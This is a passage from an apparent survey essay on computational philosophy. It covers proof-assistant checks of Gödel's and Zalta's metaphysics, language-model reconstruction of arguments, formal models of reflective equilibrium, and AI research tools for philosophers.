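In his notes, Gödel defined an essence of x as a property that necessarily implies all of x's properties, without requiring that x have the essence itself. Scott added that requirement, φ(x), when he transcribed the notes.

Without it, the axioms contradict each other. Nothing could have the property of not being identical to itself, so it is trivially true that anything with that property would have every other property too. The property therefore counts as an essence of every individual. By D3, if some individual has necessary existence, then every accessible world must contain something that is not identical to itself. No world contains such a thing, so nothing could have necessary existence. But A5 makes necessary existence positive, and the first step of the proof showed that, for any positive property, something could have it.

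LEO-II found this contradiction automatically. According to Kirchner and colleagues, it did so partly by blind guessing, substituting "is not identical to itself" for a variable that could stand for any property. A person looking for someone's essence has little reason to try a property that nothing could have. The 2013 report mentions the result in one line, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo presented a full account in 2016.

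Philosophers had overlooked the contradiction, which supports the claim that people are poor at checking such arguments. But the discovery did limited damage to the argument, because Scott's version already included the clause that removes the contradiction. Gödel had also included the clause in an earlier draft, so he probably left it out of the 1970 notes by accident.

### Modal collapse

Scott's axioms are consistent, but they imply that every truth is a necessary truth, a result called modal collapse. Jordan Howard Sobel discovered this by hand, and automatic provers later confirmed it, although *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019) reports that the provers needed a little human help in one formalisation.

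To see why it follows, take any truth, for example that it is raining in Vienna. By the main argument, a God-like being x exists, and x has the rather artificial property of being such that it is raining in Vienna. Being God-like is an essence of x, so it necessarily implies all of x's properties, including this one. Since a God-like being exists at every accessible world, it is raining in Vienna at every accessible world. The same reasoning applies to every other truth, so nothing could have been otherwise, and one might conclude that nobody has free will.

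Several philosophers have tried to change the axioms so that God's necessary existence still follows but the collapse does not. C. Anthony Anderson kept only the half of A1 which says that if a property is positive, its negation is not. This leaves room for neutral properties, such as being in a city where it is raining. He also had to revise the definitions of essence and God-likeness to make the argument valid again. Melvin Fitting instead restricted which properties can be positive. In his version, if honesty is positive, then an honest person could not have failed to be honest, which is not how people ordinarily think of good qualities. Kirchner and colleagues report computer checks showing that the main theorem still follows in both versions and the collapse does not.

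The repairs also create a problem for theology. In Scott's version there can be only one God-like being. If x is God-like, all its properties are positive, including the property of being identical to x. Any other God-like being would need that property too, and so would be x. Anderson's version allows several God-like beings that differ in neutral properties. A believer who uses these arguments may therefore have to choose between proving that there is only one God and allowing that things could have been otherwise.

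### The Lean version and the questions left open

In 2025 Benzmüller and Scott published a much larger computer study, with thirty Isabelle files covering Gödel's notes, two ways to repair them, Scott's version and many variants. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026), Benzmüller translated all thirty into Lean.

He produced the translation, including the proofs, by working interactively with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He didn't have to trust Claude's work, because a program parsed 548 statements in both versions and found every pair identical, and Lean's kernel checked the proofs. That comparison was possible only because the original was already formal.

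The Lean version lists the assumptions behind each theorem. Scott's main theorem and modal collapse need accessibility to be symmetric but need no other condition on it, and the contradiction in Gödel's notes needs no condition on it. The derivation above doesn't have to assume that some world is accessible from every world, because the axioms already imply this. If no world were accessible from a given world, anything would be trivially necessary there, including the existence of something not identical to itself, so that result would not be a contradiction. But every property would also necessarily imply every other, so all properties would be positive, which A1 rules out.

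These lists show only what one proof used. Benzmüller's first proof of the contradiction also depended on the assumption that at least one individual exists, but only because an automatic step happened to use it. To show that an argument needs an assumption, one has to find a countermodel without it. Nitpick had done this for symmetry by refuting Scott's main theorem in both K and S4.

Benzmüller also turned the study into a test for automatic provers. Between them, six provers proved 232 of its 294 theorems within a minute each, without being given any of the intermediate results. They proved none of the 45 statements that the 2025 study had refuted or left open.

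Benzmüller's companion paper, *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), takes up the open questions. One was whether Scott's argument still works in S4, without symmetry, if one replaces A3 with a broader axiom from Gödel. This axiom makes any conjunction of positive properties positive, and in a footnote Gödel allowed "any number of summands". Benzmüller suggested in a July 2026 talk that AI systems might help with the open questions, and he had proofs within a day. He held them back because they seemed to use expressions that modal logic does not have.

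The embedding treats worlds as ordinary objects, so a proof in Lean can use the claim "this is world w", although the modal language of Gödel's argument has no names for worlds. Such a proof can be correct in Lean without being an argument in modal logic. With Claude's help, Benzmüller wrote a program that searches proofs for these expressions, and concluded that every theorem of the 2025 study has a proof without them. Björn Lindheim, using a group of Claude agents, found a proof with a forbidden expression that an early version of the program failed to flag, and Benzmüller corrected the program.

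The answer to the S4 question was yes, but the proof was disappointing because it depends on the conjunction of no properties at all, which is allowed because "any number" includes zero. Benzmüller thought this too trivial to be convincing, so he required at least two different properties, and the answer was still yes. However, in one of the two repaired versions of Gödel's notes, the same restriction makes it provable that a God-like being is impossible, unless one also narrows another clause. Whether God's existence is provable or refutable in that version depends on how one reads a footnote and a definition, and Lean can only show what follows from each reading.

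### Zalta's theory of abstract objects

Researchers have also formalised entire metaphysical theories. The most ambitious is Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects, which covers things such as numbers, possible worlds and fictional characters. In this theory, an object can have a property in two ways. A real detective exemplifies being a detective, which is the ordinary way. Sherlock Holmes is an abstract object that encodes being a detective, meaning that the property is part of what defines him, but he is not a real detective. For any condition on properties, the theory includes an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet that condition.

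This principle leads to a paradox unless the theory limits which properties there are. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify. By the principle, there is an abstract object a that encodes K and nothing else. If a exemplifies K, then it encodes a property it does not exemplify. The only property it encodes is K, so it does not exemplify K. If a does not exemplify K, then it encodes a property it does not exemplify, namely K, so it exemplifies K.

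Zalta knew about this paradox and had blocked it by prohibiting expressions like the one that defines K. When Daniel Kirchner encoded the theory in Isabelle, he found that the prohibition didn't apply if the forbidden part was inside a description, such as "the object that encodes F". *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2017) reported the paradox, and Zalta revised the theory. It now permits the expressions but no longer assumes that each picks out a property.

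The computer version has also led to new theorems. Zalta had shown that his theory implies at least six distinct properties. The model in Isabelle contained at least 16, which suggested that the theory might imply 16 too. The researchers then found a proof. They couldn't take the number from the model, since a model can have features that the axioms don't imply. Kirchner therefore added a layer to the formalisation in which proofs may use only Zalta's axioms and rules.

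### The choice of logic

A proof assistant can only confirm that a conclusion follows in a particular logic. Scott's main theorem follows in KB and S5 but not in K or S4, which lack the principle that whatever is true is necessarily possible. Philosophers can dispute whether this principle holds for the kind of possibility the argument is about. The phrase "there is" is also ambiguous, since it can cover everything that could exist or only what exists at the world in question. Benzmüller and colleagues point out that it is unclear from Gödel's text which he intended, although the choice affects which results one can prove.

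In *Many Logics, One Methodology*, Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) call for proof assistants that let users choose and compare logics. They object to "logical imperialism", in which a system has one logic built in and its users stop noticing it. For example, some libraries define 1/0 as 0, which makes it a theorem that there is a number equal to 1/0. The convention is useful because it lets programs rewrite (x + y)/z as x/z + y/z without first checking that z is not zero. Benzmüller and colleagues don't want to abolish it, but they worry that future users and AI systems will mistake such conventions for facts about mathematics.

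Philosophers could instead look for a single logic rich enough for every purpose, and Zalta's theory is a serious attempt at one. Benzmüller and colleagues object that anyone who rejects one of its distinctive commitments, such as the distinction between encoding and exemplifying, would have to work against the system. They add that Kirchner detected the paradox by studying Zalta's theory from outside, within another logic.

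The logic that Benzmüller and colleagues use to encode other logics is itself classical, so their pluralism may be less thorough than it looks. They respond that they chose classical logic for its good software, and that researchers could replace it too. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to compare several modal logics, but it will not satisfy a philosopher who thinks classical reasoning is sometimes invalid, because for now the computer would use that reasoning to establish what follows in her own logic.

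When Isabelle rejects a formalisation, the researcher has to decide whether the argument is bad or she has misunderstood one of its terms, which can be useful. She then tries another version. David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call this process computational hermeneutics, after the theory of interpretation, and *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) develops it as a way to make the meaning of concepts explicit. It resembles reflective equilibrium, with a computer to check what each revision implies. The researcher still has to judge which version best captures what the author meant.

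### How much calculation has settled

Computers come closest to fulfilling Leibniz's hope when they find a contradiction. Nearly everyone agrees that contradictory axioms cannot all be true, so the results about Gödel's notes and Zalta's theory didn't depend on anyone's intuitions, and both theories needed repair. A proof that some premise is unnecessary is almost as good, since both sides of a dispute can accept it.

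Modal collapse is less decisive. It is a reason to reject at least one of Scott's axioms for people who think some things could have been otherwise. But a follower of Spinoza, who thought nothing could have been otherwise, might welcome the result. As with Gettier's refutation, people still have to decide which claim to give up.

A computer also can't determine whether the axioms are true. A1 requires either being left-handed or not being left-handed to be positive. Gödel wrote that he meant positive "in the moral aesthetic sense", which gives little help in deciding which of the two is positive. Benzmüller and Scott also reversed the axioms to apply to non-positive properties. The reversed axioms imply that a being with all of the non-positive properties necessarily exists. Isabelle and Lean accept both proofs, so anyone who believes in the God-like being but not the evil one needs a reason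 from outside the proofs.

These successes also come from an unusually favourable part of philosophy. Gödel and Zalta wrote their axioms in symbols, so researchers had relatively little to interpret, though they still had to make choices about quantifiers, footnotes and accessibility. Most philosophers write in prose and leave some of their premises unstated, so somebody has to work out what the argument is before a proof assistant can check it.

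## Reconstructing arguments from prose and computing coherent positions

In philosophy, argument reconstruction means finding the conclusion of an argument written in ordinary prose, listing the premises the author stated, and supplying the ones the author took for granted. Language models have become fairly good at this. Researchers have also written programs that start from a set of reconstructed arguments and calculate which overall position fits them best.

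### From a passage to numbered premises

In his letter to Menoeceus, Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. "Nothing to us" could mean that death isn't bad for us or that we shouldn't fear it. On the first reading, the argument might go:

1. While a person exists, her death has not come. (stated)
2. Once her death has come, she does not exist. (stated)
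3. Something can be bad for a person only if she exists at some time when it is present. (unstated)
4. Therefore, her death is not bad for her.

The argument is valid with premise 3 and invalid without it. Numbering the premises also makes it clear that 1 and 2 are the same claim, since each rules out a time at which she both exists and is dead. Few people would dispute that claim, so the argument depends on premise 3, which is missing from the sentence.

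Another reader could fill the gap differently. Earlier in the letter, Epicurus wrote that everything good and bad lies in sensation. The missing premise may therefore be that something can be bad for a person only if she experiences it while it is present, along with the obvious point that she must exist to experience anything. This version is also valid, but it is open to a different objection. Thomas Nagel described a man who never finds out that his friends betray him. If the betrayal is bad for him even though he never experiences it, the case is a counterexample to the second version. It is not a counterexample to the first, because the man exists the whole time. Both versions fit the text, so a critic of Epicurus has to decide which argument she is answering.

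One could also fill the gap lazily by adding the premise "If 1 and 2 are true, then her death is not bad for her." A premise of this kind makes any argument valid, however bad. Validity is therefore a weak test of a reconstruction, which also has to be faithful to what the author meant.

For longer debates, people often draw an argument map, a diagram with claims in boxes and arrows showing which claims support or attack others. A map of this debate would have an arrow from Nagel's case to the premise about experience and none to the premise about existence.

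### Systems that reconstruct arguments

*DeepA2* (2021), by Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson, was an early system for reconstructing arguments automatically. They trained a language model to convert an argument from one form to another, for example from the text to a list of quoted reasons, or from premises in English to logical formulas. They could then chain these conversions in different orders. They generated the training arguments from logical templates. Depending on the order of the conversions, 94 to 97% of the reconstructions were valid when the inferences were simple, but only 59 to 70% when they were complex. The share of valid reconstructions dropped by a similar amount when the text left out or obscured parts of the argument, as real texts usually do.

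Later systems add a solver, a program that checks the logic. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called GAAR. A language model first looks for fallacies and then writes out the premises and conclusion. The model translates these into first-order logic, and a solver determines whether the conclusion follows, usually by looking for a case where the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. If the argument passes, the solver deletes any premise that isn't needed to prove the conclusion, and the model translates the formulas back into English. A judge model then compares the result with the original text, checking whether each premise is accurate and whether any essential premise is missing or any premise is superfluous. If the reconstruction fails one of these checks, the system tries again with the judge's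 comments.

AAR, an earlier engine from some of the same researchers, also had a solver but gave the judge only one coarse criterion. All of its reconstructions were valid, but a judge model comparing them with GAAR's for faithfulness preferred AAR's in only 21% of non-tied comparisons. AAR had been built for reviews of AI conference papers, and it tended to turn arguments from evidence into strict deductions. Ryu and colleagues also found premises that were too general. For instance, the claim that a particular medicine relieves cold symptoms could become the claim that all medicines do. Such a premise may well make an argument valid, so the solver would not catch it.

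The solver made less difference to faithfulness. When Ryu and colleagues simply asked GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, to reconstruct the arguments, 81% of its reconstructions were valid. In the faithfulness comparison, they did almost as well as GAAR's, winning 49% of the time. GAAR ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also the judge and might favour its own output. GAAR also makes an argument from evidence valid by adding a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", so a perfect validity score doesn't mean much for those arguments.

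The translation into logic seems to cause fewer errors than the steps before it. In a human check by Ryu and colleagues, 99.0% of Claude's translations from English premises into formulas were accurate, while its verdicts on faithfulness were right 89.5% of the time. But these premises were already tidy sentences. The system that translated students' proofs into Lean misrepresented almost a fifth of the incorrect steps, so a low error rate on clean premises may not carry over to flawed arguments, which philosophers most want to catch.

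### Training on reconstructions

Philosophy teachers have students reconstruct arguments because they expect it to improve the students' general reasoning. Ryu and colleagues tested whether the exercise also helps language models. They used GAAR to reconstruct 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, a New York Times opinion column and other sources, and called the resulting dataset Arguinas. Language models had written more than half of the arguments. A typical reconstruction had about eight premises, about 41% of which were missing from the original text.

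They trained two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the reconstructions and then on each of seven tests of reasoning about arguments. For comparison, they trained other copies only on the tests. The largest gain was on questions about American civil procedure, where training on the reconstructions first raised the smaller model's score from 47.2 to 58.5 and the larger one's from 54.7 to 62.9. On the other six tests, which included judging which of two arguments is more convincing and identifying an unstated premise, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.9 points.

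Training on the argument texts without the reconstructions raised the legal scores much less, to 48.6 and 57.9, so the models did learn something from the reconstructions themselves. But two older datasets of simpler, more artificial reconstructions produced roughly three quarters or more of the legal gain. Arguinas had a clearer lead on some of the other tests.

The results were mixed for models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. One such model, also with 4 billion parameters, scored 65.4 on the legal questions before training on any reconstructions, higher than either of the newly trained models. Training on Arguinas lowered that score to 61.8 but raised the model's scores on five of the other six tests. The study therefore supports the modest claim that practice in reconstructing arguments is useful for a small model early in its training. All seven tests had answer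 keys, some based on human ratings, and none was about philosophy.

### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

Even perfect reconstructions would leave a philosopher with valid arguments whose premises and conclusions conflict. She would then have to decide which claims to keep, usually by the method of reflective equilibrium. Critics have long complained that descriptions of this method are too vague to apply. Beisbart, Betz and Brun responded in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021) with a version that a computer can run.

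Their model starts with a pool of sentences about some topic, including the negation of each, and a fixed set of valid arguments that link them. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts. She may accept claims that conflict once their implications are worked out, but not a sentence and its direct negation. Her theory, T, is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The model scores her position by adding up three things, with weights α that sum to 1:

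Z = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)

A, which they call account, measures how well the theory matches the commitments. S, systematicity, is higher when a few principles imply many sentences. F, faithfulness, measures how much survives of C₀, the commitments she started with. The formulas are:

A = 1 − (a/N)²

S = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)²

F = 1 − (f/N)²

N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations. To get a, one adds 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every sentence that the theory implies but the person hasn't taken a view on. The theory has p principles and implies q sentences, including the principles themselves. The person has dropped or reversed f of their starting commitments.

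Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example based on the trolley cases, with four sentences:

- Judge: a judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- Switch: a bystander may divert the trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- Bridge: a bystander must not push the man off the bridge to save the five.
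- Prohibition: a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Prohibition implies that Judge and Bridge are true and Switch is false. Suppose someone initially accepts Judge, Switch and Bridge and has no view on Prohibition. Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

The computer first looks for the best theory, holding the commitments fixed. If Prohibition is the only principle, it contradicts one commitment and implies one sentence she has no view on, so a is 1.3 and A is 1 − (1.3/4)² ≈ 0.894. S and F are both 1, so the total is 0.55 × 0.894 + 0.35 + 0.10 ≈ 0.942. She could instead adopt her three judgements as three separate principles. That fits her commitments better (A ≈ 0.994), but S falls to 0.75 and the total to 0.909, so the computer chooses Prohibition.

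The computer then holds the theory fixed and searches for the best commitments. If she accepts Prohibition and reverses her view on Switch, A rises to 1 and F falls only to 0.9375, for a total of 0.994. No further change improves the score, so the process stops. She now believes that the bystander must not divert the trolley, although most people think he may. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 2008 article is the source of the example, reached the same conclusion, but here the result depends heavily on the weights. The table compares this position with one that keeps all three judgements as principles and rejects Prohibition, first with Freivogel's weights and then with more weight on faithfulness.

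| | Accept Prohibition, reject Switch | Keep all three judgements, reject Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.9375 | 1 |
| Total, weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.994 | 0.913 |
| Total, weights 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.975 | 0.988 |

With the second set of weights the process ends in the right-hand column, and the bystander may divert the trolley after all. The two sets differ in how much a simple theory counts relative to one's initial judgements, which moral philosophers already argue about. Freivogel picked the first set because it often led the process to a full equilibrium, a position with the highest possible score in which the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else. That is a sensible reason to use those weights in a simulation, but not to think they lead to the truth about trolleys. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge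 the problem and leave open whether the method itself, the topic or the individual thinker should set the weights. They also point out that there is no general answer to the old complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, because it depends on the weight given to faithfulness.

The arguments in the pool matter just as much. If someone thinks diverting a trolley isn't the kind of killing that Prohibition forbids, the inference from Prohibition to the falsehood of Switch disappears. With the original weights, the process then ends with both Prohibition and Switch as principles. Misreading one word when reconstructing an argument can therefore change the answer, and the program can't detect the mistake. In this version, a position with no view on Switch would score slightly higher (0.994 against 0.978), but the process doesn't find it because it changes the theory and the commitments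 one at a time.

Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process always stops and never lowers the score. In 500 runs from random starting commitments on a pool of seven sentences, it reached the highest possible score 95% of the time, and about three quarters of those results were full equilibria. Realistic pools are much larger. One detailed application of reflective equilibrium to a precautionary principle involved more than a hundred elements. A person can accept, reject or have no view on each sentence, so a hundred sentences allow 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) sets of commitments, far too many for a computer to check.

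### Whether different starting points lead to the same end

Freivogel tested how often people with different starting judgements would reach the same equilibrium by simulating 13,000 random sets of arguments, each with two random sets of starting commitments. Only about half of the 26,000 runs reached a full equilibrium. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) the two equilibria were the same.

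The process did bring people closer together. Only 7% of the pairs of starting positions were compatible, meaning that someone could hold both without contradiction, compared with 31% of the pairs of final positions. However, many of the starting positions contradicted themselves, and such a position can't be compatible with any other. Since a full equilibrium is always consistent, some of the improvement comes from each person removing contradictions from her own beliefs. When Freivogel measured similarity sentence by sentence, the typical increase was slight.

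Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, were more pessimistic. In their model, people consider one case at a time, as philosophers do when someone thinks up a new thought experiment. A case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle is a central example plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, a person can change the central example, change the limit, suppress the intuition or postpone the case.

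In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, a principle covers any case that differs from its central example in at most one feature. Suppose the central example has the features YYYN, and someone feels sure that the principle should also cover NYYY, which differs in two. She can move the central example to YYYY or to NYYN. Either would cover the new case, but they treat other cases differently, so two people with the same principle and the same intuition can revise the principle differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model to make equilibrium easy to reach, and every simulated person reached one. The simulated people still tended to end up with different principles, and could do so even when they shared their intuitions and their starting principle. Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that when real communities agree, it is probably because their members influence one another.

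These models are too simple to reliably estimate how often real philosophers would converge. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four variants of the 2021 model in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. Their results depended so much on the pool size and the weights that they could draw no general conclusion about how well any variant performs.

Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and ran the process from every possible set of starting commitments, 2,186 for each. The runs that reached a full equilibrium typically ended in one of only about 22 positions, so the method rules out a great deal. But in all 30 sets, every sentence in the pool belonged to some full equilibrium, and so did its negation. A sentence and its negation can't both be true, so some of these coherent positions must contain false beliefs, and the score doesn't show which ones. Freivogel responds that people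 who discover that others have reached very different equilibria should doubt their own and keep revising. The simulated people can't do this because they don't talk to each other in these models.

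## AI as a philosopher's assistant

The reflective equilibrium programs can find many coherent positions, but people still have to choose among them. Many philosophers who want to use AI favour a similar division of labour in all their work, with software finding papers, suggesting objections and drafting definitions, and a person deciding which are any good.

### The case for building the tools

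Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, compare AI to the invention of writing, which freed philosophers from depending on memory and let them learn from people they could never meet. They describe six kinds of tool, ordered from the mundane to the speculative:

- Recommendation tools suggest relevant papers, objections and questions, perhaps while a philosopher is drafting.
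- Synthesis tools summarise the literature and keep encyclopedias up to date.
- Systematizing tools record which claims support or conflict with which others.
- Simulation tools answer as a particular philosopher, or a believer in a particular view, would.
- Formalizing tools translate ordinary sentences into logic.
- Reasoning tools take in hundreds or thousands of claims and work out which sets are consistent and what follows from them.

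Writing when GPT-4 was new, Clay and Ontiveros expected the first three kinds of tool within a decade, but claimed only a good chance of formalizing and reasoning tools by 2100. Their forecast for formalizing was too cautious, since Claude already formalized tidy premises well in Ryu and colleagues' study.

Their argument for a duty to build these tools has six premises:

1. The tools would make philosophers much better at tasks such as finding alternatives to their views, finding relevant literature and detecting errors in their own reasoning.
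2. Philosophers who are better at these tasks are likely to reach more philosophical truths.
3. Philosophy makes progress when philosophers reach more truths.
4. Useful tools of this kind are likely to be possible within a decade.
5. The tools will be much less useful unless philosophers help to develop them.
6. Philosophers should put effort into progress in proportion to how much they can increase it.

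Clay and Ontiveros conclude that philosophers should work on the tools now and use them as soon as they exist. The duty belongs to the profession as a whole, so not every philosopher has to take part, just as ethics can be valuable without everyone having to become an ethicist.

The second premise is harder to defend than it looks. Someone who detects more of her own errors will presumably get closer to the truth, but a tool might give a physicalist a better reply to the zombie argument and give her opponent a better version of the argument. Both would then reason better without changing sides, which Chalmers called sophisticated disagreement. Clay and Ontiveros predict that tools that also put philosophers in touch with one another would lead them to agree for the right reasons, but nobody has tested this yet.

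Clay and Ontiveros insist on keeping a person involved, because someone has to check whether one claim supports another. In one of their proposals, philosophers would submit sets of premises and inference rules to something like a journal. Other philosophers would review the sets and add those they accepted to a shared system that could draw further conclusions. Reviewers could easily agree about validity, but Clay and Ontiveros also want them to reject submissions that are too far from being sound, and physicalists and their opponents would disagree about which ones those are.

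### Finding and mapping the literature

Philosophers already have specialised tools for literature search. In February 2026, Himmelreich and Meyer presented PhilLit, a free program that runs on Claude, in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. A user enters a question and receives an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words, organised around positions and arguments, with an annotated bibliography. According to Richard Chappell, a philosopher who tried it, one AI agent divides the topic into areas, others search each area, another plans the overview and a last one writes it. Himmelreich and Meyer say a review costs 9 to 13 dollars on average, though Chappell's first one cost a little over 20.

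Ordinary chatbots have a bad record with citations. A 2023 study by William Walters and Esther Wilder found that 55% of the 222 works cited in papers written by GPT-3.5 did not exist. To avoid this, PhilLit takes papers only from searches of academic sources such as PhilPapers and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It then compares every title, author, journal, volume, page range and year with database records and deletes any detail it can't confirm. The bibliography may therefore lack details such as a volume number, but it shouldn't contain invented papers.

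This check can establish that a paper exists, but not that it defends the view the overview attributes to it. Gallant Lab's *literature review toolkit*, a similar program from the University of California, Berkeley, has the same limit. According to its documentation, "Only facts are checked by machine." Its AI agent also writes each summary from the paper's abstract, without the full text. A philosophy abstract may state a conclusion and leave out the premise that everyone disputes, so a philosopher using the toolkit would still have to read the paper.

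Himmelreich and Meyer don't claim to know how good PhilLit's overviews are. They announced two studies in which philosophers would assess reviews on topics they knew well. One reader worried that such a tool would reinforce the profession's habit of citing prestigious work and ignoring the rest. Himmelreich replied that they hadn't built in any correction for bias, but he expected PhilLit to be less biased than asking colleagues and following citations. He may be right, but his prediction also needs testing.

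Claudistotle's *Philosophy Research, Automated* advertises a tool that turns a rough idea into a finished paper and simulates peer review. Himmelreich and Meyer reject this use because they want philosophers to put in a hundred times the research effort rather than publish a hundred times as much.

*The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, a prize-winning 2024 essay by Noichl, proposes using language models to map what philosophers have written. For a pilot study, Noichl collected 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI. A small language model first picked out phrases that looked like names of positions. GPT-4o then recorded each position with a definition, a number from −1 (the author rejects it) to 1 (the author accepts it), and the passage that showed the author's stance most clearly. This produced 6,059 distinct positions. Noichl used them to draw a map in which papers on similar topics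 lie close together but papers on opposite sides of a dispute form separate groups. For example, supporters and critics of John Searle's Chinese room argument, which is meant to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding, ended up in different clusters.

A philosopher new to a subject could use such a map to find the main camps quickly. But Noichl judged it by whether its structure looked sensible and reported no error rate for the 6,059 positions. He preferred mapping because he found models poor at philosophical argument. When he had several models debate, they mostly repeated commonplaces. He admitted in a footnote that OpenAI had released a model with markedly better reasoning a few weeks after he wrote the essay.

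### Raising objections and imitating philosophers

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 philosophers at 14 American departments about how they work for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*. The philosophers' ideas most often began with a puzzle that came up in conversation or while reading. Conversation also forced them to justify things they had taken for granted, and some rehearsed debates in their heads. They said a good interlocutor is charitable but willing to push an idea further.

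None of the 21 interviewees thought that language models could reliably help with this. They called the models "boring", "anodyne", "bland" and "cowardly". They complained that the models stayed neutral when a philosopher would have defended a view, and waited for instructions when a philosopher would have asked a question. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4 to interviewees with little experience of language models, and developers have released much stronger models since, so the complaint about quality may be out of date. But the interviewees' description of a good interlocutor still applies, and a model that agrees with its user would not meet it.

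One way to get philosophical opinions from a language model is to have it imitate a philosopher. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on the works of Daniel Dennett, who denied that anyone can really conceive of zombies. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Experts on Dennett's work picked his answer out of the five 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. For two of the questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants did little better than chance at telling the model's answers from a human philosopher's.

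*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models, takes this as evidence that models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, at least for non-specialists. But the participants judged who had written short answers, not whether the reasoning in them was good. A philosopher who asks a model what Dennett would say about her new objection also needs it to be right about an argument he never discussed, and she can't check the answer with him because he died in 2024.

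Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI* describes a much less formal experiment, in which a reader named Kelly Truelove asked ChatGPT to predict how philosophers would comment on the PhilLit post. ChatGPT correctly predicted concerns about reliability, hidden bias and the effect on graduate students. But it underestimated how many philosophers would object to the whole idea because they consider searching and reading the literature part of doing philosophy.

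*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) is more optimistic, describing AI systems as powerful tools for philosophical exploration and perhaps even worthy partners. It reports that Google searches found no earlier source for many of the systems' more striking phrases. This is some evidence that the systems were not merely copying, though a new phrase may still express a bad argument.

### Turning a broad concept into measurable parts

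Concepts such as fairness and empathy also cause problems outside philosophy. A company that wants to measure whether its chatbot shows empathy must first decide what counts as empathy. Social scientists call this step systematization. It resembles conceptual engineering because people judge the result by how well it serves a purpose.

*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of systematizing a concept with OpenAI's o3 model. In the direct method, the model received a description of the task, a required format and a list of quality criteria. In the second method, one AI agent surveyed the literature, several others played experts who proposed ways the concept might show up in text, and two more drafted and criticised the result. The output was a set of sentence patterns with slots to fill. One pattern for hateful language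 covers any text that refers to a target group and expresses hatred toward it, and it comes with a list of kinds of group and kinds of expression.

They applied both methods to hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. For comparison, they translated a published human account of each concept into the same format. An expert then scored the three versions from 1 to 5, where 5 is best.

| | Hate: direct | Hate: several agents | Hate: published | Empathy: direct | Empathy: several agents | Empathy: published |
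|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Usable for measurement | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fine distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The AI versions usually matched or beat the published ones, but this doesn't show that o3 is better than human experts. The published papers weren't written for this format and may have lost something when adapted to it. Each concept also had only one rater, a co-author of the study who could often recognise how a version had been made. Agarwal and colleagues use the scores to find strengths and weaknesses, not to prove that the methods work.

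The most common weakness was inconsistency within a single document. In one version, the definition of a target group mentioned several protected characteristics, but the list of groups left some of them out and added migration status. Another entry was circular, defining references to race and ethnicity as "references to groups by race and ethnicity". A philosopher would notice these mistakes quickly, and fixing them is easier than writing definitions from scratch. The elaborate method didn't clearly produce better definitions. Its main advantage was a written record of the sources and discussion behind each decision.

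Agarwal and colleagues also labelled the same texts according to each version and measured how well one set of labels predicted another, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). For hateful language, the scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. For empathy, labels from the two AI versions predicted each other with scores of about 0.3, but comparisons with the published version scored only 0.12 to 0.17. The published version rated empathy on scales, while the AI versions divided it into categories. The low scores don't show which division is better. A researcher has to decide that based on what she wants to measure, and the study didn't test whether any version leads to better measurements.

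### The Counterexample Game

Conceptual analysis tests philosophical skill more directly. Graduate students sometimes play a game in which one proposes a definition, another finds a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it with 20 concepts, including friend, game, neighbor, lying and forgiving.

Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition of each concept. One instance of a model (a separate run with no access to the others) then produced a counterexample. Another instance revised the definition to deal with it, and the process repeated. The instructions for revisions prohibited changing the subject, making the definition trivial or simply listing exceptions.

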